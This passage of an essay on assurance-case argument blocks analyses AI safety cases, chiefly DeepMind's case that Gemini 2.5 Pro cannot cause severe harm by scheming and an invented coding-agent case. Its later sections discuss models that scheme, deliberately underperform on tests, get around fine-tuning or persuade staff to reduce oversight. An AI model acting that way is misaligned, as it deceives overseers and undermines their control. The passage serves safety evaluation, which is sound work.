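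Whenever premises joined by "and" support a claim, an author can call the step a decomposition by treating the premises as parts and putting whatever is missing in the side-claim. This makes it easy for five types to cover most of the steps in existing cases. Coverage therefore matters less than whether knowing the type helps an author write a better step or a reviewer find a fault.

Knowing the type of step probably helps a reviewer with the escape example. A reviewer who treats the step as a decomposition will ask whether the list is complete, and may notice that nobody has checked that the exits are unlocked. Knowing the type helps less with the pipe, because the usual questions about a substitution do not lead directly to asking whether other specialists agree. Researchers could test the types by planting faults in several arguments and comparing reviewers who know the types with reviewers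 who don't.

### Arguing from a denial

The five types are designed to build support for a claim, and they are poorly suited to showing that a claim is false. If a tank has two pumps, "both pumps work" may support "the tank will drain". But if one pump is broken, the other may still drain the tank. Concluding from the broken pump that the tank won't drain is the fallacy of denying the antecedent.

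Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024), in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*, therefore treat every claim as true, false or unsupported. If a subclaim is false, its parent claim becomes unsupported, not false. They make one exception, for substitutions that lead from a measured claim to a useful claim. The useful claim becomes false if the evidence strongly contradicts it, as when tests reveal failures.

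Most defeaters don't make a claim false either. An ordinary defeater, which Bloomfield and colleagues call exploratory, is a comment on the argument that reviewers can attach to any node. The affected claim then counts as unsupported until somebody refutes the defeater, however good the other evidence is. If an investigation confirms the doubt, the claim remains unsupported and the author has to revise the case. The claim does not become false, because a doubt such as "the inputs may be unrepresentative" is not the exact opposite of "the test process is trustworthy".

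An exact defeater is the negation of the claim it points to, so exactly one of the two is true. If the defeater is unsupported, so is the claim. An author can therefore establish "the system is safe" by refuting "the system is unsafe", an approach called eliminative argumentation. Bloomfield and colleagues trace it to Francis Bacon, who proposed in 1620 that one could establish a scientific theory by refuting every reason why it might be false.

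An exact defeater introduces a denial as a step in the main argument, which none of the original five types does. An exploratory defeater only comments on the argument. By December 2025, Bloomfield and Rushby counted the exact defeater, or negation block, as a sixth type.

The benefit of the new block is psychological. Bloomfield and colleagues illustrate it with a newly installed electric light. The eliminative argument starts from the denial "the light is faulty", lists a faulty bulb, a faulty switch and faulty wiring as the possible reasons, and refutes each of them. This works only if nothing else can make the light faulty. A positive argument would show that the bulb, the switch and the wiring all work, and would need the same premise, so the two arguments need much the same evidence. But an author who has to write down reasons why the light might be faulty is less likely to look only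 for evidence that it works. Bloomfield and Rushby still prefer positive arguments, but they cite reports by Diemert and Joyce, among others, of successful eliminative arguments for real systems.

Under the rules that Bloomfield and colleagues published in 2024, the eliminative argument does not quite reach its conclusion. The three possible faults are joined by "or", and the parent claim of such a step is true if the side-claim and at least one subclaim are true, and unsupported otherwise. Refuting all three faults would therefore leave both "the light is faulty" and "the light works" unsupported.

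The step shows only that a faulty bulb makes the light faulty, but elimination requires the converse, that a faulty light must have one of the listed faults. If the author established both, they could legitimately conclude that the denial is false. Bloomfield and colleagues make the same point about steps joined by "and", but their Clarissa software does not draw the conclusion because it does not interpret the wording of claims. In May 2024 the software did not yet support reasoning by refutation.

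The author must also make sure that the denial is exact, which is hard in ordinary language. In a longer version of the example, "the bulb has a long life" serves as the denial of "the bulb is OK now but wears out". Both are false if the bulb is already broken. But an author who learned that the bulb did not have a long life would conclude, by the rules, that it was working now. Bloomfield and colleagues ask the author to explain in the justification why the two claims are opposites, and suggest that both may need more precise wording.

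### When either of two barriers is enough

A laboratory stores a toxic gas. If the gas leaks, a fan can blow it out through a roof vent, or shutters can seal the room. Either barrier is enough to keep the gas out of the corridor. Someone writing the safety argument might want to make one subclaim about the fan and another about the shutters, and join them with "or".

To use such a step, however, the author has to establish at least one of the two subclaims. Suppose each barrier fails in 1 leak in 100, and the parent claim is that gas reaches the corridor in at most 1 leak in 1,000. Neither barrier meets that limit alone, so a subclaim that either does would be false. If their failures were independent, both would fail in only 1 leak in 10,000, so together they would meet the limit. An "or" between the barriers cannot express this, because the argument depends on how often they fail together.

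Bloomfield and colleagues also reject "or" for a system with two redundant subsystems, because nobody knows in advance which one will be working. They propose three subclaims joined by "and": both subsystems are working, only the first is working, and only the second is working. Taken literally, these contradict each other. They make sense as three cases to examine, and the author also has to show that at least one barrier will nearly always work. For the laboratory, the subclaims would be:

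- When both barriers work, the gas stays out of the corridor.
- When only the fan works, the gas stays out.
- When only the shutters work, the gas stays out.
- Both barriers fail in at most 1 leak in 1,000.

The case in which both the fan and the shutters work needs its own evidence. If the shutters seal the vent while the fan is running, the rising pressure may force gas under the door.

By contrast, "or" is the right choice for an author who wants to show that the gas can get out, because one way is enough, such as a power cut that stops both barriers. This matches De Morgan's law, by which denying "P and Q" amounts to asserting "not P or not Q". But refuting one premise of the safety argument does not show that the gas will escape, since a fan that runs below its intended speed may still clear the room. Each subclaim in the "or" therefore has to describe a real way for gas to reach the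 corridor.

Clarissa has a separate block for decompositions joined by "or". Bloomfield and colleagues preferred this to a single block read as "and" in a positive argument and as "or" in a negative one. With a separate block, the author has to choose "or" deliberately, and assessors can see the choice.

They also use "and" when two kinds of evidence support the same claim, such as testing and static analysis for "no unreachable code". Some authors treat the two kinds as alternatives, so that a reviewer who dislikes one can rely on the other. Bloomfield and colleagues object that an "or" would let an author finish only one, which would defeat the purpose of offering both. Bloomfield and Rushby also require both subclaims to be sound, although their confidence rule for diverse support treats the two more like an "or". They acknowledge that this departs from the usual link between logic and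 probability.

Under the strict "and", if reviewers reject the static analysis, the parent claim becomes unsupported, even if the tests alone would have satisfied them. Oddly, the author can then restore support by deleting the static analysis from the case. The rule makes sense when neither method is enough alone. If one is enough, the author could rest the claim on it and mention the other in the justification.

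### How many logical forms there are

In their 2022 report, Bloomfield and Rushby use a single diagram for substitution and concretion, with one parent claim, one subclaim and one side-claim. They describe calculation as "much like" decomposition, except that the claims are about the values of quantities. The following list sorts the steps by logical form and includes the exact defeater and the "or" decomposition.

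| Logical form | Type | What the name reminds a reviewer to ask |
|---|---|---|
| One subclaim | Concretion | Is this what people mean by the vague claim? |
| One subclaim | Substitution | Do the objects match, or does a theory connect the properties? |
| Several subclaims joined by "and" | Decomposition | Is the list complete, and do the parts interact? |
| Several subclaims joined by "and" | Calculation | Does the formula apply to this system? |
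| Evidence | Evidence incorporation | Where did the records come from? |
| Denial | Exact defeater | Are the two claims exact opposites? |
| Several subclaims joined by "or" | "Or" decomposition | Is each subclaim enough by itself? |

The original five types therefore have only three logical forms. Even the distinction between one subclaim and several is slight, because the side-claim is also a premise. The extra names are useful only if they lead people to ask questions they would otherwise not ask.

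Two examples suggest that the name "concretion" does this. In the positive argument about the electric light, the top claim rests on subclaims that the bulb, the switch and the wiring are each OK. A defeater objects that the light also has to keep working. In the diagram, this defeater attacks the side-claim that the three subclaims are enough. Bloomfield and colleagues note that in a fuller case it would probably attack a missing concretion, because the argument relies on an unstated reading of "OK" as "OK now".

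The other example is a case fragment on AI-enabled cyberattacks by Barrett and colleagues, which uses only decomposition, substitution and evidence incorporation. They mention that a critic could add a further defeater, that the fragment considers only monetary harms. If they had written a concretion of "harm", they would have had to defend that limit in its side-claim. The two examples are modest support for keeping concretion as a separate type, because in both the authors noticed the problem without it.

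Overlap between the types can also lead a reviewer to miss a question. For example, the step "the water is safe to drink because its lead content is below the legal limit" could be called a concretion or a substitution, and it needs the questions that go with both. If the author calls it a concretion, a reviewer will ask residents what they mean by "safe", and the residents will probably mention bacteria. If the author calls it a substitution, the reviewer will ask a toxicologist whether that much lead is harmless.

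The same is true of the system that has to respond within 10 ms. A reviewer who treats the step as a decomposition by component would ask whether a subsystem is missing, while one who treats it as a calculation would ask whether the times can simply be added. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest a separate list of likely defeaters for each type, but a reviewer who used only one list could miss one of these problems. It would be better to use the lists for every type that could plausibly apply.

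A rule of thumb in the December 2025 report makes the labels less arbitrary. Bloomfield and Rushby generally expect a block either to combine several subclaims or to infer something new from them, but not both, so they often place a substitution above a decomposition. Under this rule, the argument about the gas leak needs two steps. A decomposition combines the subclaims into "the alarm works and the workers have practised leaving", and a substitution then leads from that claim to "the workers will escape". Separating the second step makes it easier to see that the argument relies on an assumption about how people behave in an emergency. The author could support that assumption with records of surprise drills.

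### Theories and templates

A large case can contain hundreds of steps, and choosing a type for each one does not determine which subclaims to write. A theory, such as the one about young drivers, can supply them. Some theories come with a template, a ready-made piece of argument with placeholders for the details.

Bloomfield and Rushby describe a template whose top claim is "requirements for *x* are correct". To use it for a small drone's safety monitor, an author replaces *x* with the monitor's name throughout. The template applies only to requirements written in CLEAR, a notation developed by Honeywell, so the author should check that condition first.

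They compare their templates to subroutines, and those of other methods to macros. A macro copies text into a program, and an ordinary template likewise copies part of a diagram into the case, where reviewers have to check every copied step. Their own templates include the justification for each step, so specialists can review the whole argument once. Later reviewers then check whether the theory comes from a reliable source and suits the system, and whether the evidence is good enough. Barrett and colleagues suggest that industrial committees might standardise some theories, including the evidence and side-claims that each one requires.

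A template gives more guidance than a type of step, but its conditions are harder to state because they have to cover every inference in the template, in every setting where someone might use it. The side-claim of a single step has to cover only one inference. Suppose a company writes a template for arguing that a fire alarm is loud enough, based on the volume measured at the factory and the distance to the furthest desk. Every step may be sound for offices, but the argument fails for a recording studio with soundproof doors, which the company may never have thought to exclude. An author working step by step would have had to write a substitution from the factory to the studio and say why the two match.

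Templates are also the only place where Bloomfield and colleagues would use "or" in a positive argument. Their template for a long-lasting light accepts either an LED bulb or a bulb labelled as lasting 10,000 hours. Each installation uses one kind of bulb, so whoever writes its argument develops only that branch.

### Thirty schemes or two moves

Much longer lists of argument types exist. Douglas Walton's book on argument schemes describes about 30, including argument from analogy and argument from expert opinion. Each scheme comes with critical questions, which Bloomfield and Rushby compare to defeaters customised for that kind of argument. Argument from expert opinion has six, including how credible the expert is as a source. For the claim about the pipe, these questions are much more useful than a general question about substitution.

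A longer list makes it harder to choose. If all 30 schemes had six critical questions, there would be 180 questions, and an author would still have to decide which scheme applied. The five types are meant to prevent this "bewilderment of choice", although counting the nine kinds of decomposition separately gives 13 types. A sensible compromise would be to keep the five names and add specific questions for common special cases, such as a substitution that relies on an expert. Yuan and Kelly have already applied schemes and critical questions to assurance.

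The questions could also come from doubts raised about real systems. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) classifies defeaters using publicly available safety cases. The paper leaves user studies to future work, so it does not show whether the classification helps anyone find a fault.

At the other extreme, King, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Reasoning Graphs*, use only two types of reasoning step. Their method estimates how likely it is that an AI agent, a program that carries out a task by using tools over many steps, has completed its task correctly. It works from the record of a single run. A language model starts with the claim that the agent succeeded and develops it with two moves:

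- Decomposition splits a claim into subclaims that are each necessary and are together sufficient.
- Particularization restates a general claim in terms of the specific task, without changing its meaning.

Suppose an agent had to fix a function that calculates averages. The model might split success into "the reported bug has been resolved" and "no new defects were introduced", then restate the first as "the modified loop processes every intended index exactly once". The model attaches evidence from the record to the claims at the bottom and notes whether each item supports the claim, undermines it or leaves it unverified. A language model then gives each of these claims a probability, and the method multiplies the probabilities.

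Both moves require the parent claim to be equivalent to its subclaims. This is stricter than Assurance 2.0, which only requires the subclaims to imply the parent claim. Equivalence means that one false subclaim makes the parent claim false, so the method does not need a negation block.

King and colleagues tested the method on three sets of tasks, covering software repair, office work and long tasks that need special skills. With an open-weight model called Qwen-3.8 27B, the average gap between the stated confidence and the actual success rate was 9, 13 and 11 percentage points. When they just asked the same model how confident it was, the gaps were 18, 49 and 41 points. The method did less well at telling successful runs from failed ones. Given one of each, it would rank the successful run higher about 57%, 62% and 65% of the time, compared with 66%, 60% and 65% for just asking the model.

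Drawing the graph accounted for little of the improvement. In a separate test on 495 runs, the gap was 35 points when the model built the graph and then gave a single overall figure, but 10 points when it scored each claim and the method multiplied the results. Multiplying probabilities lowers the overall figure, which helps when a model is overconfident. This probably doesn't explain all of the improvement, because the method kept its lead after King and colleagues used separate data to correct every method for overconfidence. The gaps were then 13, 7 and 6 points, compared with 19, 16 and 14 for simply asking.

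Two moves are enough here partly because other kinds of reasoning happen outside the graph. King and colleagues defined success for each kind of task, which amounts to a concretion of the top claim. For software repair, the agent had to meet every requirement in the problem report without breaking anything else. Assurance 2.0 would show the inference from the record to each bottom claim as a substitution, but here it happens inside the language model that assigns the probabilities. A reviewer can see the evidence and the resulting probability but has no side-claim to question.

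The steps that the graphs do contain were often faulty. King and colleagues asked three language models to judge whether each particularization had kept its meaning. The judges found that 14% to 59% of Qwen's had, depending on the judge and the set of tasks, compared with 37% to 75% for GPT-5.6 Sol, a stronger model. Yet Qwen's confidence figures were closer than Sol's to the actual success rates on all three sets, so accurate average confidence figures are not evidence that the individual steps are sound.

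The graphs can still help someone find a mistake. In one office task, the agent tried to create a support case with a status the system did not allow, then corrected it. The graph included the error but not the correction, so the claim that the agent had followed the rules received a probability of only 10%. This reduced the overall figure to 8%, although the agent had completed the task. A user could use the graph to trace the low figure to that one claim, find the correction in the record and overrule the estimate.

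## What published cases and reviews show

King and colleagues could compare their graphs with tasks with known outcomes. Assurance cases written by people offer little evidence of that kind, because most are confidential and the published examples that use the five blocks are mainly outlines, templates and invented cases.

### Templates from 2020 to 2024

An early example came from a project on self-driving vehicles by Adelard, City University and three Japanese partners. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020), in *TIGARS*, outlined a case for a generic vehicle that relies heavily on decomposition. After splitting trustworthiness into present and future, they divided the vehicle into components and the components' behaviour into attributes. They often left out side-claims "for conciseness", although a split by component needs one to deal with interactions.

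The blocks could express the structure of this case, but the evidence to complete it was missing. Bloomfield and colleagues found that methods for verifying machine learning were too immature to support claims about how the learned components behave. They concluded that the significant new challenges lay in reasoning and evidence rather than structure, and proposed an early version of Assurance 2.0 in response.

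A year later, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) often did the same in 135 pages of templates that Adelard wrote for Dstl, the research laboratory of the UK's Ministry of Defence. Yet one of their longest arguments supports a side-claim. To show that a vehicle is acceptably safe, the author argues that it meets its safety requirements, which has the form of a substitution. The side-claim is that the requirements cover everything needed for safety, and a whole template develops this into claims that the requirements are well-defined, complete and valid. An author who left out the side-claim for brevity would also leave out the argument in that template.

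Doubts fit the five blocks less well. Bloomfield and colleagues used a calculation block to revise the confidence in a claim to account for a list of defeaters. They acknowledged that this "calculus of confidence" was still a research topic and that the assessment would often be qualitative. In those cases, the block does not compute a value, as its definition requires. Validation of the templates consisted of feedback, including two workshops with defence staff and outside experts. The next step was to apply the templates to a specific vehicle.

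*Safety case template for frontier AI*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI and what is now the UK AI Security Institute, relies mainly on decomposition and substitution. The argument goes from cyber risk in general to particular kinds of attack, then to test tasks that stand in for those attacks, and finally to an AI system's results on the tasks. *Safety case template for frontier AI* includes side-claims as numbered claims in the diagram, but leaves three of them as assumptions without evidence:

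- Conventional and novel attacks together cover all the attacks that matter.
- The choice of tasks and the pass marks are the only aspects of the test suite that matter.
- Weak effort by the evaluators and deliberate underperformance by the system are the only important reasons why a test might understate its abilities.

The first is true by definition, since a novel attack is one that isn't conventional. The other two could be false. For example, a suite with suitable tasks and pass marks might still contain too few tasks to distinguish skill from luck.

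Novel attacks were also hard to fit into the argument, because nobody can test a system on an attack that nobody has thought of. The template relies on monitoring for such attacks after release. It attaches the monitoring evidence, a plan for revising the case and an emergency protocol directly to the claim that the system poses no risk of novel attacks, which is a large inference to make in a single step.

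### Fifty simulated experts

In February 2025, Barrett and colleagues expanded this part of the template into three diagrams, with details invented for illustration. They used decomposition, substitution and evidence incorporation, and wrote out the side-claims. One branch contains the seven-day limit on detecting a new type of attack and taking the AI system offline. Another contains the claim that an AI-enabled attack will do no more than $1 billion of harm in seven days. A substitution supports that claim with the past record, in which no novel attack caused losses above $1 billion in the seven days after its detection.

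Because each step is explicit, a reader can see that the two branches cover periods that start at different times. The seven-day limit includes the time taken to detect the attack, but the past record counts only losses after detection. An attack that did most of its damage before anyone noticed it would be consistent with the record and could still cause more than $1 billion of harm.

Barrett and colleagues also tried to make estimates of confidence more repeatable. In the Delphi method, experts give separate estimates, see a summary of everyone's answers and revise their own. Barrett and colleagues used 50 instances of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI language model, as the experts, in roles such as economist and futurist. The panel went through up to five rounds, stopping early if the standard deviation of its estimates fell below 10 percentage points. On 100 questions from the forecasting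 website Metaculus, the panel's probabilities matched the actual frequencies of events more closely than those of the site's human forecasters did.

The panel then estimated how likely each of eight defeaters to the 2024 template was to hold. It put seven of them between 62% and 73%, and the eighth, that a model might scheme and get around fine-tuning, at 19%. Over ten runs, the estimates had standard deviations of 4 to 7 points.

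This shows that the procedure is repeatable, but not that the estimates are accurate. Fifty copies of one model have the same training and can make the same mistakes. The forecasting questions also had definite answers by a fixed date, whereas nobody can say exactly when "cyber risks may outpace monitoring" has come true. The panel's seven estimates are too close together to help much in deciding which of those defeaters to investigate first. The 48%, 81% and 56% in the incident-response example did not come from this panel.

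### DeepMind's argument about scheming

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* describes the most detailed published attempt to apply Assurance 2.0 to another organisation's argument. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the review for three months, or about four person-months. Some had not worked on safety cases before. They had little contact with DeepMind, which clarified the top claim before they began and could comment on a draft near the end.

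DeepMind's argument has two branches:

- To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both top human-level stealth and basic situational awareness, meaning a working knowledge of its own circumstances, such as how people oversee it.
- Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these.

The second branch divides into two alternatives, "the model lacks the stealth" and "the model lacks the awareness". Each rests on the claims that certain test tasks are a good guide to the ability and that the model did badly on them.

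Let H stand for "the model can cause severe harm", S for "it has the stealth" and A for "it has the awareness". The argument is then

H → (S and A)

not S or not A

therefore not H

The second line is equivalent to "not (S and A)", so the model lacks something it needs according to the first line. The argument is valid, and DeepMind only had to show that the model lacks one of the two. But "awareness" has to mean the same thing in both branches. The reviewers describe it as "basic" in the first and "sufficient" in the second, so an author would need to confirm that these are the same level.

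The reviewers nevertheless listed the "or" as a breach of CAE. The guidance they followed discourages it because an author often needs both subclaims to be confident enough in the conclusion. They recommended changing it to "and" and gave two defeaters: a model with stealth but no awareness could still do harm if its prompt supplied the information it needed, and a model with awareness but no stealth could persuade staff to reduce their oversight.

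These are good objections, but they are objections to the first line. If either is right, a model can cause severe harm without having both abilities, and H → (S and A) is false. Changing the "or" in the second line does not make the first line true. The author would have to weaken the first line as well:

H → (S or A)

not S and not A

therefore not H

This argument is also valid, but it needs more evidence because the author has to show that the model lacks both abilities. It would still fail if a model with neither ability could cause severe harm. Another of the reviewers' defeaters is a reason to think this is possible, because the tools and information around a model might partly supply both abilities.

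Another reason to be wary of the original "or" is that a model that deliberately underperformed on tests could make the judgements on both sides of it wrong at once. Suppose an assessor is 80% confident that the model lacks the stealth and 80% confident that it lacks the awareness. If the two judgements were independent, the assessor could be 96% confident that the model lacks at least one. If they were always wrong together, the figure would be only 80%. When Barrett and colleagues reused the argument in August 2026, they rated its dependence on a single method of testing as a high-severity defeater.

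### Breaches of notation and faults in reasoning

The reviewers made two lists, one of breaches of CAE and one of about 20 defeaters. An editor could quickly fix some of the breaches, but others leave the conclusion unsupported. DeepMind had already raised half of the defeaters.

| What the reviewers found | Notation or reasoning? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| An "or" joins two subclaims | Notation | The guidance discourages it, but the inference is valid |
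| The top claim refers to "model X" and "deployment Y" | Mostly notation | Naming the model is easy, but the text describes the deployment only loosely |
| Steps have no side-claims | Both | The diagram is incomplete, and nobody has stated what the inference depends on |
| Evidence connects directly to claims | Both | An argument node is missing, and so is the reasoning that belongs in it |
| "Severe harm" and the two abilities have no precise definition | Reasoning | A reviewer cannot tell whether the premises are true |
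| The top claim covers all harm from misalignment, but the argument covers only scheming | Reasoning | The conclusion does not follow |
| Defeaters remain unresolved | Reasoning | Known doubts could change the decision |

The top claim in the diagram is broader than the argument for it, which is a serious mismatch but easy to repair. The claim is that the model could not cause severe harm "even if it was misaligned", but the argument covers only harm by scheming. A misaligned model could also do harm openly, or by pursuing the wrong goal without hiding anything. Adding "by scheming" to the claim would make it match the argument. The claim is also stronger than the paper's abstract, which calls the model "almost certainly incapable".

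The missing definition of "severe harm" caused more trouble. The reviewers could not assess the case without one, so they adopted their own, in effect writing the concretion that DeepMind left out. They defined severe harm as losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident. They then challenged DeepMind's premise that humans under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, but only one of their two counterexamples meets their definition. A faulty software update by the security company CrowdStrike in 2024 cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone, while a trading error at Knight Capital in 2012 cost more than $460 million. Both were also accidents, so they count for less against a narrower premise about people who set out to cause harm secretly.

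The reviewers described the direct links from evidence to claims as a lack of evidence incorporation. One claim linked this way is that the test tasks reflect the stealth that real scheming would require. This is a useful claim, so it should rest on a measured claim about what the tasks contain. If DeepMind only added an evidence incorporation node, the diagram would have the right shape but still lack an explanation of why the tasks resemble real scheming.

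Another claim, that the model performs worse than humans on the tasks, looks more like a measured claim. But the human comparison groups were small and their results noisy, and Barrett and colleagues note that the model did better than the humans on two of the five stealth tasks. A measured claim would have to give the result for each task, and the author would then have to explain why the other three results outweigh those two.

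### Weighing the evidence in practice

Two of the reviewers tried weighing the evidence as Bloomfield and Rushby recommend. For each claim, they asked whether the test results would be more likely if the claim were true than if it were false. They answered in five categories, from "strong confirmation" to "disconfirmation", rather than in numbers, because the probabilities would have been highly subjective and the tests overlapped.

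The evidence moderately confirmed that the model does not reliably show the two abilities on DeepMind's tasks, but only weakly confirmed that it lacks them in the form that would matter in deployment. Nine of the 11 tasks on situational awareness required the model to notice that it had to change a configuration file before it could finish its work, so the reviewers counted about three distinct tests instead of 11. A model that understood its situation could also fail such a task because it was bad at using tools.

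They found the process valuable because it made them examine the evidence from different angles, but said its outputs "were not directly useful". They recommended it if time permits. This agrees with Bloomfield and Rushby's view that the questions matter more than the numbers. It is less encouraging for anyone who wants to use the weight of evidence to decide whether an argument passes a threshold.

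The review shows that people who did not write a case can use Assurance 2.0 to find serious faults in it. It is less clear how much of the method they needed, since the reviewers write that, with closer contact, they could have rejected the case quickly on grounds they discovered "very early on". They also judged the case by the standards of a deployment decision without knowing whether DeepMind had used it for one or had written it only as research. A case meant to explore a form of argument might reasonably leave gaps that would be unacceptable in one meant to justify a release.

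### RobotCorp, an invented case

Barrett and colleagues published a more complete example in August 2026, as part of a study of how decision-makers can show that they understand a safety case. In the example, a fictional company called RobotCorp makes robots that work alongside people, and wants its programmers to use a coding agent based on Gemini 2.5. Four people developed the case over 12 weeks, playing the roles of safety experts and decision-makers.

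The top claim is that the agent has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over the next three months. Unlike DeepMind's case, this one includes a concretion, which defines unacceptable harm as a loss above $10 million, any death, or more than one casualty. But the definition covers harm over the robots' whole lifetime, while the top claim covers only three months. If the agent writes faulty code in the first month and a robot kills someone two years later, it is unclear whether the death counts.

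Decompositions then divide up the permitted risk. Harm that involves human malice may have a probability of up to 1 in 20,000, and harm without malice has the same limit. Mistakes and scheming each get half of the second share, or 1 in 40,000. A side-claim states that every scenario belongs to exactly one branch, so the shares can be added. The next step splits scheming into harm through the robots' code and harm through the company's other systems. The shares for this step had not yet been set, but the code branch already had a limit of 1 in 40,000, which is the whole allowance for scheming. Because the claims contain numbers, it is easy to see that any risk from the other systems could take the total over the limit.

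The case has two features that are not among the five blocks. "Delegation" nodes hand a branch to a separate safety case, so the top claim still covers malice and mistakes, but this case gives no argument about them. A "confidence-building" step has three legs: the agent cannot scheme, physical limits on the robot prevent harm, and checks on the code catch sabotage. This resembles diverse support, but the authors acknowledge that they still need to justify how the legs together achieve 1 in 40,000. The first leg reuses DeepMind's argument, which the authors consider flawed and expect to remove.

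Many of the steps have side-claims, but much of the evidence is marked "to be gathered". The authors do not expect the case to be logically valid at this stage. During the exercise, they changed the decision the case supports from whether to deploy the agent to whether to pay for more work on its controls. The case can therefore show how authors use the blocks to plan an argument, but not whether the finished argument would be persuasive.

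It does provide a little evidence that the blocks help. The authors wrote out the substitutions in DeepMind's argument, such as the one from human stealth to AI stealth, to find simplifications that might be "true enough" for the decision. They tested four, and none qualified. Three became defeaters, and a new argument about oversight replaced the fourth. However, the team already had the April review, which had criticised several of the same assumptions, so the blocks may only have helped them organise doubts they already knew about.

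### Does the method help?

None of these works compares cases written with the blocks to cases written without them. Their authors also overlap. Robin Bloomfield, who helped to invent the blocks, is an author of four of the six, and the 2024 template acknowledges his feedback. Stephen Barrett led the other study and is the first author of both works from 2026. Such overlap is normal in a small field, but it means that outsiders have contributed little of the evidence.

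The April review came closest to a comparison. Each reviewer read DeepMind's paper and noted concerns before the team began its structured analysis. But the same people did both, in that order, so the extra months or discussion with colleagues might explain any faults they found later. Barrett and colleagues (2025) cite an external review that uncovered a risk of accidental launch in a missile defence system. One person involved partly credited the reviewers' different mindset, since they were not trying to confirm that the system was safe. Outsiders might have found many of the faults in DeepMind's case for the same reason, whatever notation they used.

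A controlled comparison would give several authors the same system and evidence, and randomly assign them to write an argument with or without the blocks. Independent experts would then look for unstated conditions that the arguments depend on. Suppose authors omit such a condition in 40% of steps without the blocks and in 20% with them. Researchers would need about 80 steps from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and more in practice, because steps by the same author tend to share faults. Short arguments would be more practical than full cases, because 20 reviews like the one of DeepMind's case, at four person-months each, would take more than six years of work.

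The study should also record how long each group takes. If the blocks halve the omissions but double the time, a team might do better to write without them and use the time saved for a second reviewer.

Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 practitioners about how they gain confidence in safety cases. At most two named Assurance 2.0. Only one had a positive view of putting numbers on confidence, while 13 had negative views. The interviews show that few of these practitioners used Assurance 2.0, but they don't show whether it works.

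Finding out whether safety cases of any kind prevent accidents is even harder. Where a regulator requires one for every plant, researchers have no similar plants without one to compare. Even with a comparison group, they would need a very large amount of data. If safety cases halved the rate of serious accidents from 1 in 1,000 plant-years to 1 in 2,000, researchers would need records of about 70 accidents to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Those records would have to cover roughly 47,000 plant-years with safety cases and as many without.

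Changes to the systems would be quicker to study. When a reviewer finds a fault in a case, the developers may add a safeguard, gather more evidence or just reword the claim. Regulators could publish how often each happens without revealing confidential parts of the cases. If developers nearly always just reworded the claim, there would be reason to doubt that the cases were making the systems safer.
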